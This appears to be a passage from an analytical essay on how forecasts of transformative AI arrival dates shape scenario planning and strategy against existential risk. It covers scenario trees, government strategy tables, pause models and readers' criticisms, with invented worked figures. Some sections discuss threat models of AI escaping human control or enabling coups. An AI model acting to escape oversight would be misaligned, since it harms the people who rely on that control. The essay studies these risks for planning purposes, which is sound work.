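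- The risk is therefore 29.5% if TAI is early and 15.5% if it is late. Weighting these by 40% and 60% gives a total risk of 21.1%.
- Chip restrictions cut the chance of an early arrival to 20%. The total risk falls to 18.3%.

The calculation gives the strategy's effect on existential risk directly, which Katzke considers the main advantage of the method. With a grid, the planner would have to work out separately what each scenario means for that risk.

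Katzke also calls the method fragile because it works only if the researchers get the map right at the start. In the example, suppose that chip restrictions also drive some of the work to less careful developers, which lowers the chance that safety methods are ready for a late arrival from 70% to 60%. The risk after a late arrival then rises to 19% and the total returns to 21.1%, so the policy's whole apparent benefit came from leaving one arrow off the map. Katzke adds that safety engineers in other fields have moved away from cause-and-effect diagrams for similar reasons and now prefer to study complex systems as a whole.

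The causes can also form loops, which are hard to show on a simple map. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that awareness of what AI might do already affects public feeling and expert debate, and that these may change decisions about AI. On this view, planners should let futures branch according to how society responds, instead of drawing a technical path and adding social effects at the end. A frightening forecast might lead to a ban that makes it wrong, or to a race that makes it come true sooner. By its own account, the paper does not offer a systematic procedure for building scenarios from this idea, so planners still have to choose the branches themselves.

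### Fixing the date and varying the route

All the methods so far vary the date. Qureshi's 2025 report for Convergence Analysis instead has TAI arrive by 2035 in every scenario and varies only the route to it.

Five of the seven scenarios come from a tree of questions about the next ten years. The first question is whether developers can keep improving AI by training it with more computing power. If they can, the remaining one is whether AI will also begin to do AI research, which Qureshi calls direct recursive improvement.

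If developers instead run into a serious obstacle, such as a shortage of data or electricity, indirect feedback, such as new investment in response to successful products, might get them past it. If that fails too, progress depends on whether AI takes over enough AI research, and on whether this speeds progress up, merely keeps it going, or achieves too little to matter. Qureshi added two scenarios outside the tree that depend on a new approach to building AI:

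| Scenario | Serious obstacle to using more computing power? | What leads to TAI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | No | More computing power |
| Rising Tide | Yes | Indirect feedback, such as investment, overcomes the obstacle |
| New Spark | Yes | AI research by AI keeps progress going at about its present pace |
| New Engine | Yes | AI research by AI makes progress faster |
| Dual Engine | No | More computing power and AI research by AI |
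| LLM Hybrid | Makes little difference | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning or new ways of learning |
| Intelligent Network | Makes little difference | Many narrow systems that are transformative together |

A tree needs fewer cases than a grid. A full grid of Qureshi's four parameters would have 16 cells, even after merging cells that differ only in the strength of a process that never starts. The tree leads to TAI in five places because it leaves out questions whose answers would not change the outcome. In Rising Tide, for instance, TAI arrives by 2035 whether or not AI begins to do AI research.

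The tree has no question about how far away TAI is, so the answers alone do not determine the date. That distance helps determine whether several of the branches reach TAI by 2035 or by 2060. For example, developers might keep adding computing power without difficulty until 2035 and find that TAI needs a hundred times more. In New Spark, AI research by AI only maintains the present pace, so TAI arrives in time only if it was already fairly close.

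Keeping the date the same across scenarios lets a planner see what else matters. Qureshi suggests that the route to TAI affects which kind of transformative system comes first, how far AI has advanced beyond TAI by 2035, and how much warning people get. A government that watched only data centre construction would have a reasonable chance of anticipating Straight Path. It could miss New Engine, where much of the change happens inside a company's research department, and it might never be able to identify a single system as transformative in Intelligent Network.

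Planners can also use the tree to interpret new evidence. In Straight Path, AI never starts to improve AI significantly. In November 2026, METR judged that AI was probably behind most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which makes Straight Path less likely than when Qureshi wrote. This judgement is weaker evidence for New Engine or Dual Engine, because AI was still mostly assisting human researchers.

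The tree includes little about politics. Qureshi lists government limits on computing power among the possible obstacles, and competition between countries among the forms of indirect feedback. But no branch depends on whether the public would tolerate the next step. A world with a treaty and a world with an arms race could both follow New Engine, but they would need very different plans.

### How likely are seven plausible routes?

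Qureshi argued that several routes to TAI by 2035 should strengthen people's belief in that date, but largely accepted a reader's doubt that seven "plausibles" add up to a "likely". In the reply, Qureshi described the report as more valuable as a guide to the debate than as proof of a conclusion.

The reader had a point. If the seven routes exclude one another, their probabilities can be added, but the total depends on what "plausible" means. People use the word for both a 2% chance and a 10% chance, which would give totals of 14% and 70%. The routes can also fail together, since a collapse in investment would hurt Straight Path, Rising Tide and Dual Engine.

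Counting scenarios does not show how likely transformative AI is, because the count depends on how the author divides up the future. In an example from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), someone who lists two scenarios with transformative AGI and 20 without it might start from a probability of 2/22, or 9%, while someone who lists 20 with it and two without could start from 91%. The paper nevertheless argues, in part, that AGI is unlikely because many more paths fail to reach it than succeed. The same objection applies to that argument, since anyone can increase the number of failed paths by describing them in more detail.

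Qureshi's argument has some force for a reader who had considered only one route to TAI. Someone who believed that TAI by 2035 depended entirely on more computing power, and who expected an electricity shortage, should think TAI by then is more likely after learning about New Engine. A forecaster who extrapolated from the overall pace of progress has less reason to change their estimate, because that pace already reflects several routes.

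A simple example helps explain why Qureshi's early numerical model was so sensitive to its inputs. Suppose TAI is ten improvements away and the first takes a year. If each improvement takes 20% less time than the one before, because AI is helping, TAI arrives in about four and a half years. If each takes the same time, it arrives in ten. If each takes 20% longer, because the easy discoveries have been made, it arrives in about 26. Nobody can yet measure well how the time per improvement will change, but in this example that change determines whether TAI arrives long before 2035 or long after.

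Sarma and colleagues argue in their review for RAND that planners do not need to wait for agreement on probabilities. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, because it is plausible and would have enormous consequences. The review recommends using AI forecasts in the same way, to structure scenarios, and concentrating on the scenarios nobody has prepared for.

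That is good advice when preparation is cheap, as it is for a contingency plan or an exercise, but it is less helpful to a department that can afford only two of seven expensive preparations. Such a department would get more use from the review's other suggestion, which is to ask forecasters conditional questions, such as how a particular policy would change the timeline. For Qureshi's tree, a planner could ask for the chance that using AI to do AI research will speed up progress *if* developers run short of electricity. Forecasters might disagree less about such a question than about the date of TAI, and their answers would show which branches to prepare for first.

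### Two European exercises

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has used the date in two quite different ways. In 2025 it published five scenarios for policymakers. That December, it and RAND Europe examined how well prepared Europe was for AGI.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* builds its five scenarios from nine yes-or-no parameters, chosen from a list of 25, which give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. None of the nine is an arrival date. The closest is whether AI agents *can* make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast. The answer is "yes" even if nobody uses the ability, so this parameter tests capability in the laboratory. The team also considered a parameter for rapid adoption, defined as more than a billion weekly users, but dropped it because it depends so heavily on the others.

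The team then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For example, it ruled out scenarios in which the United States and China were in an escalating AI race but AI had not automated AI research. This rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations, and it is debatable, because two governments could race towards an ability that neither has yet. The team also left out worlds with powerful, freely available models and no large-scale misuse, which it thought plausible but less useful to policymakers. The remaining scenarios were therefore selected for usefulness, and the Centre deliberately gave them no probabilities.

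The team puts dates back in when it turns the combinations into stories. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* tells the five scenarios period by period from mid-2025, with two endings each. In one ending, called Unstable Pause, the United States and China agree in 2029 that companies may keep developing more capable models but not release them. By mid-2031, a company has a system with the research intuition of a specialised scientist in most fields, and enough chips to run tens of thousands of copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. The agreement at first keeps the system out of wide use, and then the American government allows a small trial in secure data centres. The story shows planners a world in which the laboratory date has passed but deployment has barely begun.

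Dates also make a scenario more useful because planners can check it against events. In the Plateau scenario, progress in AI capabilities has flattened by late 2026. METR's time horizons were still lengthening rapidly in November 2026, which is evidence against this. Progress may still stall later, but a planner who wants to keep Plateau will have to give it new dates and explain what causes the delay.

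However, each story ties its dates to all its other events, so a reader cannot tell whether the diplomacy would have gone better if AI had automated its own research in 2036 instead. To find out, the team would have to rewrite the story with a later date and the same politics. Covering three dates for all ten endings would take 30 stories, probably too many for most ministers to read.

In the later exercise, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used a single scenario. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. After reviewing existing forecasts, they checked whether a shortage of data, computing power or new algorithms would make AGI implausible in the near term. They found no such barrier and concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or sooner. They then treated its early arrival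 as a "working scenario", without assuming it would happen.

Negele and colleagues used the date mainly to decide whether AGI deserved attention. Having decided that it did, they asked how it might change the balance of power and whether Europe was ready. They found that European companies' models were 6 to 12 months behind the best and that Europe had only about 5% of the world's computing infrastructure for AI, and they concluded that Europe was not adequately prepared. They recommended that the President of the European Commission order a full report on preparing for AGI, which would be fairly cheap and easy to justify even if AGI came later than 2040.

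A single scenario is easy to explain to a busy official but helps little in choosing between more expensive steps. Negele and colleagues note that Europe would need a different policy if AGI arrived much later or never, but do not work out that case for comparison. Their window is also wide. A power station that takes eight years to plan and build could supply European data centres well before 2040, but not by 2030. To decide whether to build it, the Commission would have to split the window again.

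## How the date changes strategy against existential risk

If TAI arrives in 2028, people have 17 fewer years to prepare than if it arrives in 2045. They may also be dealing with different companies, governments and dangers.

### What an earlier date changes

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Full automation of AI research is one of the lower thresholds for TAI.

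| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | One of today's top American companies | Probably American, perhaps a newer company or a government project | The United States or China, about equally likely |
| Takeoff | Fast, driven mainly by better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| Governments | No binding international agreements, little use of AI | Nearly a decade of experience with AI | AI deeply integrated into society |
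| People working on AI safety | Plenty of money, little time to spend it | Time to train researchers and start organisations | More knowledge and money, perhaps less influence |

More years mean more safety research. Forethought puts the past growth of effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk, at 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But a later date could also make safety harder. Today's models get a good grasp of human values by learning from human writing, and a later TAI might come from a method without this advantage.

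If a legislature starts in January 2027 and needs five years to pass a law and bring it into force, the law will bind a system built in 2035 but not one built in 2028. A government that expects the earlier date has to use powers it already holds or ask companies for voluntary commitments. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* suggests that unemployment could be above 10% by 2035, in which case politicians might consider regulation they would reject today.

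The date also affects who is in charge. One author of the leverage essay gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else if AI research is automated in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. Building up AI safety research in China takes years, so it is worth more to someone who expects a late date. The same is true of supporting candidates for junior political office, who need time to rise.

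The dangers that matter most depend on when TAI arrives. A fast takeoff gives people little time to notice that an AI system is escaping their control, or that a few people are using one to seize power. The same author puts the risk of such a coup in the United States at about 22% for the earliest date and 7% for the latest, assuming that the United States dominates. With a later date, the world spends more years exposed to engineered pandemics and great-power war before it has superintelligence to help prevent them. Someone who expects TAI in 2045 therefore has more reason to work on defences against pandemics.

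### Three strategies for governments

A 2024 analysis compares three broad strategies under different assumptions about how soon TAI arrives and how hard alignment is. Its threshold for TAI is a system that can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically important task.

Under *cooperative development*, governments regulate AI so that trustworthy developers stay ahead and use their systems to defend against dangerous ones. Under *strategic advantage*, the United States or a group of allies takes over AI development, formally or in practice, and races to build aligned TAI first. Under a *global moratorium*, countries stop development above a certain level of capability until they know how to continue safely.

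| Alignment is | TAI in under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if TAI is extremely close | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderately hard | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger rules, sometimes strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard or impossible | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

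Cooperation works well if transformative AI arrives late, because governments have time to negotiate and researchers have time to learn. An early arrival weakens cooperation because competitors have a stronger incentive to race and attackers gain an advantage. One group can use a new weapon as soon as it works, while a whole society has to adopt the defence. If alignment is very hard, it hardly matters who wins the race, so on this analysis stopping the race is the better strategy.

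The table assumes that a planner has no prior preference among the strategies and that all three are feasible. However, the paper rates cooperation as the easiest strategy to get governments to adopt and a moratorium as the hardest. It also considers whether each strategy leaves the others open. A government that starts with cooperation can tighten its rules into a moratorium, but one that has started a race will find it hard to persuade its rivals to cooperate. That is a reason to begin with cooperation when the date is uncertain, even if another strategy would be slightly better for the most likely date.

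One of several objections from readers was that each cell assumes the planner *knows* how hard alignment is. Even a modest chance that it is hard may favour a moratorium, because a catastrophe is so much worse than a delay. The authors agreed that allowing for this uncertainty would probably strengthen the case for a moratorium. But they replied that a half-successful one could be the worst outcome, because careful developers would lose their lead and somebody else would build the dangerous system.

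Some invented figures show what this disagreement depends on. Suppose a government is 80% sure that alignment is easy. Cooperation carries a 2% risk of catastrophe if alignment is easy and 60% if it is not, for an average of 13.6%. A moratorium carries a 5% risk if it holds and 40% if it breaks down, so it is safer than cooperation if its chance of breaking down is less than about one in four.

Readers also disagreed about that chance. One thought a moratorium nearly impossible, because better algorithms will eventually let people build dangerous AI on personal computers. Another thought controlling computing power would be a harder version of the same kind of problem as controlling pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that criminals turn into methamphetamine. The first replied that some pseudoephedrine always gets through, and that even one leak would be intolerable if it could kill most of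 humanity. If algorithms keep improving, a moratorium becomes harder to enforce each year. It might therefore be easiest to enforce when the date is far off, which is when, according to the table, governments have the least reason to want one.

The reader who had raised the uncertainty about alignment also objected to the case for seeking strategic advantage. The reader argued that racing makes sense only for a government that expects to win, has good reason to think its victory would be better than a rival's, and accepts that joining will speed up the race. The authors said they had accounted for this acceleration, and that racing also requires good evidence that an arms race is coming anyway.

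*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, rates the risks of four scenarios without varying the date. The team expects AI smarter than the smartest humans in the 2020s or 2030s. It rates the risk of loss of control, misuse and war as low under an internationally agreed halt, and the risk of locking in a bad regime as medium. Under an American national project, it rates all of these risks as high except misuse.

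MIRI's team favours building an "off switch" first, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. This plan depends less on the date than a halt does, because governments can build the off switch before agreeing on when to use it, but it still has to be ready in time. MIRI's ratings of the scenarios depend on the team's view that losing control of AI is the default outcome, and someone who thinks alignment is easy would rate them quite differently.

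### Where effort counts most

People who work on AI risk often argue for concentrating on scenarios where TAI arrives early, because the danger is greater in those scenarios and fewer people would be working on it. Forethought's leverage essay accepts both reasons but finds the conclusion less obvious than it seems. It defines "leverage" as how much good an effort does if TAI arrives at a particular date, regardless of how likely that date is.

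The leverage of work to prevent AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future that people would then have. Preventing a takeover is worth less if a dictator seizes power the next year. The two authors therefore estimated the chance of a very good future, assuming no AI takeover. They multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having enough people with good values in positions of influence, and avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation.

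For one author, the results were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. For the other they were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The authors disagree greatly about how good the future will be, but both rate the middle date highest, ahead of 2027 by about 30% and 50%. In their estimates, an early date makes a coup more likely, and a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence. (The first author's published estimates for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which narrows the gap but keeps the order.)

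The choice of which date to prepare for depends on each date's probability as well as its leverage, which is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by two percentage points if the date is 2027 and by one if it is 2035, and that the future is worth 1.4 times as much in the second case. Leverage is then 2 for 2027 and 1.4 for 2035. But if 2027 has a 20% chance and 2035 has a 40% chance, the expected benefits are 0.4 and 0.56, so the researcher should prepare for 2035.

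Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now probably have the most leverage if transformative AI arrives early. Funders may have more if it arrives around 2035, because new organisations and staff need time before they can use billions of dollars. If human-level AI workers are available for a while before superintelligence, money could also buy a great deal of safety research quickly. For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively favours planning for transformative AI that is ten or more years away, because humanity is then more likely to avoid an AI takeover and benefit from the work.

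The paper acknowledges that its numbers are weak, and that a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could easily have ranked the earliest date first. Its more durable point is that saving the world from one danger is worth less if another is likely to ruin it.

### A portfolio for an uncertain date

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* starts from uncertainty about the date of TAI, giving a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. Even Kokotajlo, known for expecting TAI early, at the time gave top-expert-level AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. By those estimates, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

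The essay recommends a portfolio, in which a community divides its effort between preparing for early and late arrival dates. Most of the world should do more to prepare for an early arrival, but people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students.

A book, for example, takes about five years to have much influence. By one estimate, TAI has about a one in five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if TAI were certain to come later. Someone who puts that chance at 60% should count only 40% of that value, and might do better to write articles.

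The essay's date requires AI that is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, and a laboratory could have the necessary system before then. The chance that the book comes out after a laboratory has that system is therefore probably above one in five, even by the essay author's own estimates. Whether that matters depends on the book's subject. A book that advises companies on guarding their models has to come out before the models exist, while one on unemployment could still be useful years later.

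Splitting effort between early and late dates makes sense mainly because of diminishing returns. Suppose TAI has a 40% chance of arriving early, a community has 100 researchers, and the value of work on each case grows with the square root of the number of people doing it. The community does best with 31 researchers preparing for an early date and 69 for a late one. If the same work is worth twice as much in the early case, the best split is 64 for early and 36 for late. If every extra researcher added the same amount, all 100 should work on whichever case had the higher expected value.

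An individual does not need to divide their own time in the same proportions. If 80 of the 100 researchers are already preparing for an early date, the next person will probably do more good by preparing for a late one, even if that person expects TAI soon.

### Adding up the risk

A planner choosing between two projects can combine these considerations in one formula. Divide the future into periods. The total risk is

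R = Σ P(arrival in the period) × P(catastrophe given arrival in that period),

where Σ means adding up the results for all periods. The following figures are invented:

| Period of arrival | Chance of arrival | Risk of catastrophe if TAI arrives then | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2029 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 8.00% |
| 2030 to 2036 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 3.50% |
| Later | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.25% |
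| Total | 1.00 | | 12.75% |

Measure A, perhaps immediate security improvements at the leading companies, halves the risk in the first period, saving 4 percentage points. Measure B, perhaps a treaty, is ready only from 2030 but halves the risk from then on, saving half of 4.75 points, or about 2.4. If they cost the same and the planner can afford only one, A is the better choice.

Suppose the planner mistakes a forecast of when TAI will be in wide use for a forecast of when it will arrive. Under that forecast, the three periods have probabilities of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, and the same conditional risks give a total risk of 10%. Measure A appears to reduce the risk by 2 percentage points and B by 3, so the planner wrongly chooses B.

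The error comes from pairing the dates when TAI reaches wide use with risks that depend on when it is built. The 20% in the first row is the risk if a laboratory builds TAI by 2029, when few safeguards are ready. If half of the systems built by then reach wide use only in the 2030s, the delay does not make them less dangerous.

Adjusting the conditional risks would correct the total but might not correct the ranking. Suppose adoption comes in the same period as arrival in some cases and in the next period in others, so that both sets of dates describe the same worlds. The risks given adoption in each period could then be 20%, 15% and about 6.9%, which again give a total of 12.75%. The planner still has to know when each measure works. If arrival is the decisive moment, a treaty in 2030 comes too late for a system built in 2029, and A remains better. The treaty can still help with that system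 if the decisive moment is wide use, in which case B is better. The choice therefore depends on how the catastrophe would happen, as does the case for using the laboratory date.

The result also depends on assuming that neither measure changes the date, that each works fully as soon as it is ready, and that the last period includes any chance that TAI never arrives. If the treaty took until 2033 and arrivals were spread evenly over 2030 to 2036, it would save only about 1.6 points. If the two later periods keep their relative chances, A is the better choice whenever the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 is above about 28%, so a planner who puts that chance somewhere between 35% and 60% can choose A without a more precise estimate.

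### Choosing to delay

So far the formula has left out actions that change the date. Suppose that a third measure delays TAI, moving 10 percentage points of probability from the first period to the second. Because the risk is 20% in the first period and 10% in the second, total risk falls by 1 percentage point, which is 10% of the difference. This benefit comes entirely from the lower risk in the later period, so the delay might not reduce risk at all if nobody used the extra time to prepare.

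Even 1 point may be too optimistic. When TAI arrives late without deliberate delay, it is often because AI is hard to improve, which Forethought points out would also tend to slow takeoff. If governments delay a TAI that is easy to build, they gain years of research but may still face a fast takeoff. We therefore can't reliably infer what a deliberate delay would achieve from the risk in a later period.

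In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that people now know what to do with extra time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Using them to study the risks of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei proposes starting with independent evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and then with governments such as China's.

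Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation that includes speed limits on AI improving itself, but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Someone who doubts that assumption has much more reason to want a full stop.

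OpenAI CEO Sam Altman agreed that companies need to pace development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. President Trump, however, refused to slow down, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Companies can still slow down on their own, but only as long as they are willing to let competitors catch up.

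Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how much a limited delay could achieve. The model starts when AI can fully automate coding. If development proceeds at full speed, AI surpasses top human experts at virtually everything 18 months later, with a 75% chance of catastrophe before then. A regulator wants to cap the risk of catastrophe at about 1% a month without delaying any milestone by more than a year, because a longer delay would let a rival catch up.

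To meet the cap, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving of the danger takes nearly three months, so the work takes at least 17 of the 30 available months. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the work takes 34 months, and the regulator cannot keep both promises.

Gan suggests doing the safety research first and then repeating the original development path. In the model, computing power quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can repeat the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. The model's figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research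 is, so the 8% shows only what a year's delay could achieve.

A longer delay needs rivals to agree. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a mutual pause that everyone obeys. A 24-month pause leaves a 6.7% chance of catastrophe and a 36-month pause leaves 2.3%, assuming that takeoff at full speed would last 18 months. If takeoff would last 36 months, the same pauses leave 26.1% and 10.3%. A leader that pauses alone has only about 12 months before its rival overtakes it.

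### Reaching the capability and then pausing

A developer can delay building a system or delay using one it has already built. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines both choices from the point of view of people alive today. Bostrom assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it succeeded and medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

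Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. After *t* years the risk is P(t) = p₀e^(−rt), and life expectancy is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁.

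The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch, the chance that the launch goes well and the 1,400 years that follow. If waiting helps at all, life expectancy is highest when the risk has fallen to

P(t) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, people should launch when it reaches about 19%. If it reduces the risk by 50% a year, they should wait until it reaches about 3%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times for many combinations, including these:

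| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk today: 20% | Risk today: 50% | Risk today: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Launching immediately is often best when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves so little. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits are best when progress is neither very slow nor very fast, or when today's risk is extremely high.

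Some of these results are sensitive to the assumptions. With a 50% risk today and a reduction of 1% a year, launching now is best in the model. If people care 3% less about each successive year, waiting 29 years is best. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today, launching now is best again. With modest risk aversion added, the best wait is 4.4 years. The results for fast safety progress change much less.

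Bostrom then separates the time until the capability exists from the pause before full deployment. Safety research probably speeds up once researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. Under many settings, the best plan is what the paper calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for a few months to a few years.

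A single date for TAI cannot express this advice. Suppose the risk today is 50%, and research reduces it by 10% a year before the capability exists and by 50% a year afterwards. The figures are invented, and both plans start in January 2027:

- A company reaches the capability in January 2030 and pauses for two years. The risk at deployment is about 9%.
- It reaches the capability in January 2032 and deploys it immediately. The risk is about 30%.

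Both companies deploy in January 2032, but the first is much safer. If a rival close behind limits the pause to six months, a company following the early plan deploys with a risk of about 26%. A company that reached the capability in 2032 and also paused for six months would face about 21%. Hurrying towards the capability can therefore increase the risk, because the company gives up slow safety progress for a period of faster progress that it cannot use. Bostrom noted that it was unclear which company was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months.

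The simple version of the model also assumes that the danger from AI comes at launch. In practice, a company might lose control of a system while studying it, or somebody might steal the system. Bostrom allows for a more dangerous world during the pause by doubling the background death rate, which shortens the best pause somewhat. A large risk from the system itself would be a stronger reason to keep the pause short or to delay building the system.

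Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work may move to less careful countries or into military projects. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, progress could be explosive when the pause ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent. A leader that pauses by using up part of its lead avoids many of these problems, since its pause ends when a competitor catches up.

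The model's moral assumptions have drawn the harshest criticism. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that it leaves out future generations, whom many people care about, and most of what people want besides long and pleasant lives. Few people would accept a high risk of extinction in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Haggstrom thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. Other readers pointed out that the model ignores outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

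Bostrom replied that the paper works out what one moral view implies and does not endorse that view over all others. He added that governments already give much more weight to living citizens than to people who might exist in the distant future. That may be true, but the paper deliberately leaves out what timing gives humanity the best chance of surviving, which is the question that matters most to planners concerned with existential risk.

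In the simple model, the best wait rises from 8 months to about 29 years if a planner counts only the risk of human extinction instead of individual deaths. This assumes that the risk from AI is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year, and that the risk from everything else is 0.1% a year, which is an invented figure. No company's lead would last 29 years, so such a wait would need the kind of international agreement that Bostrom fears could become permanent.
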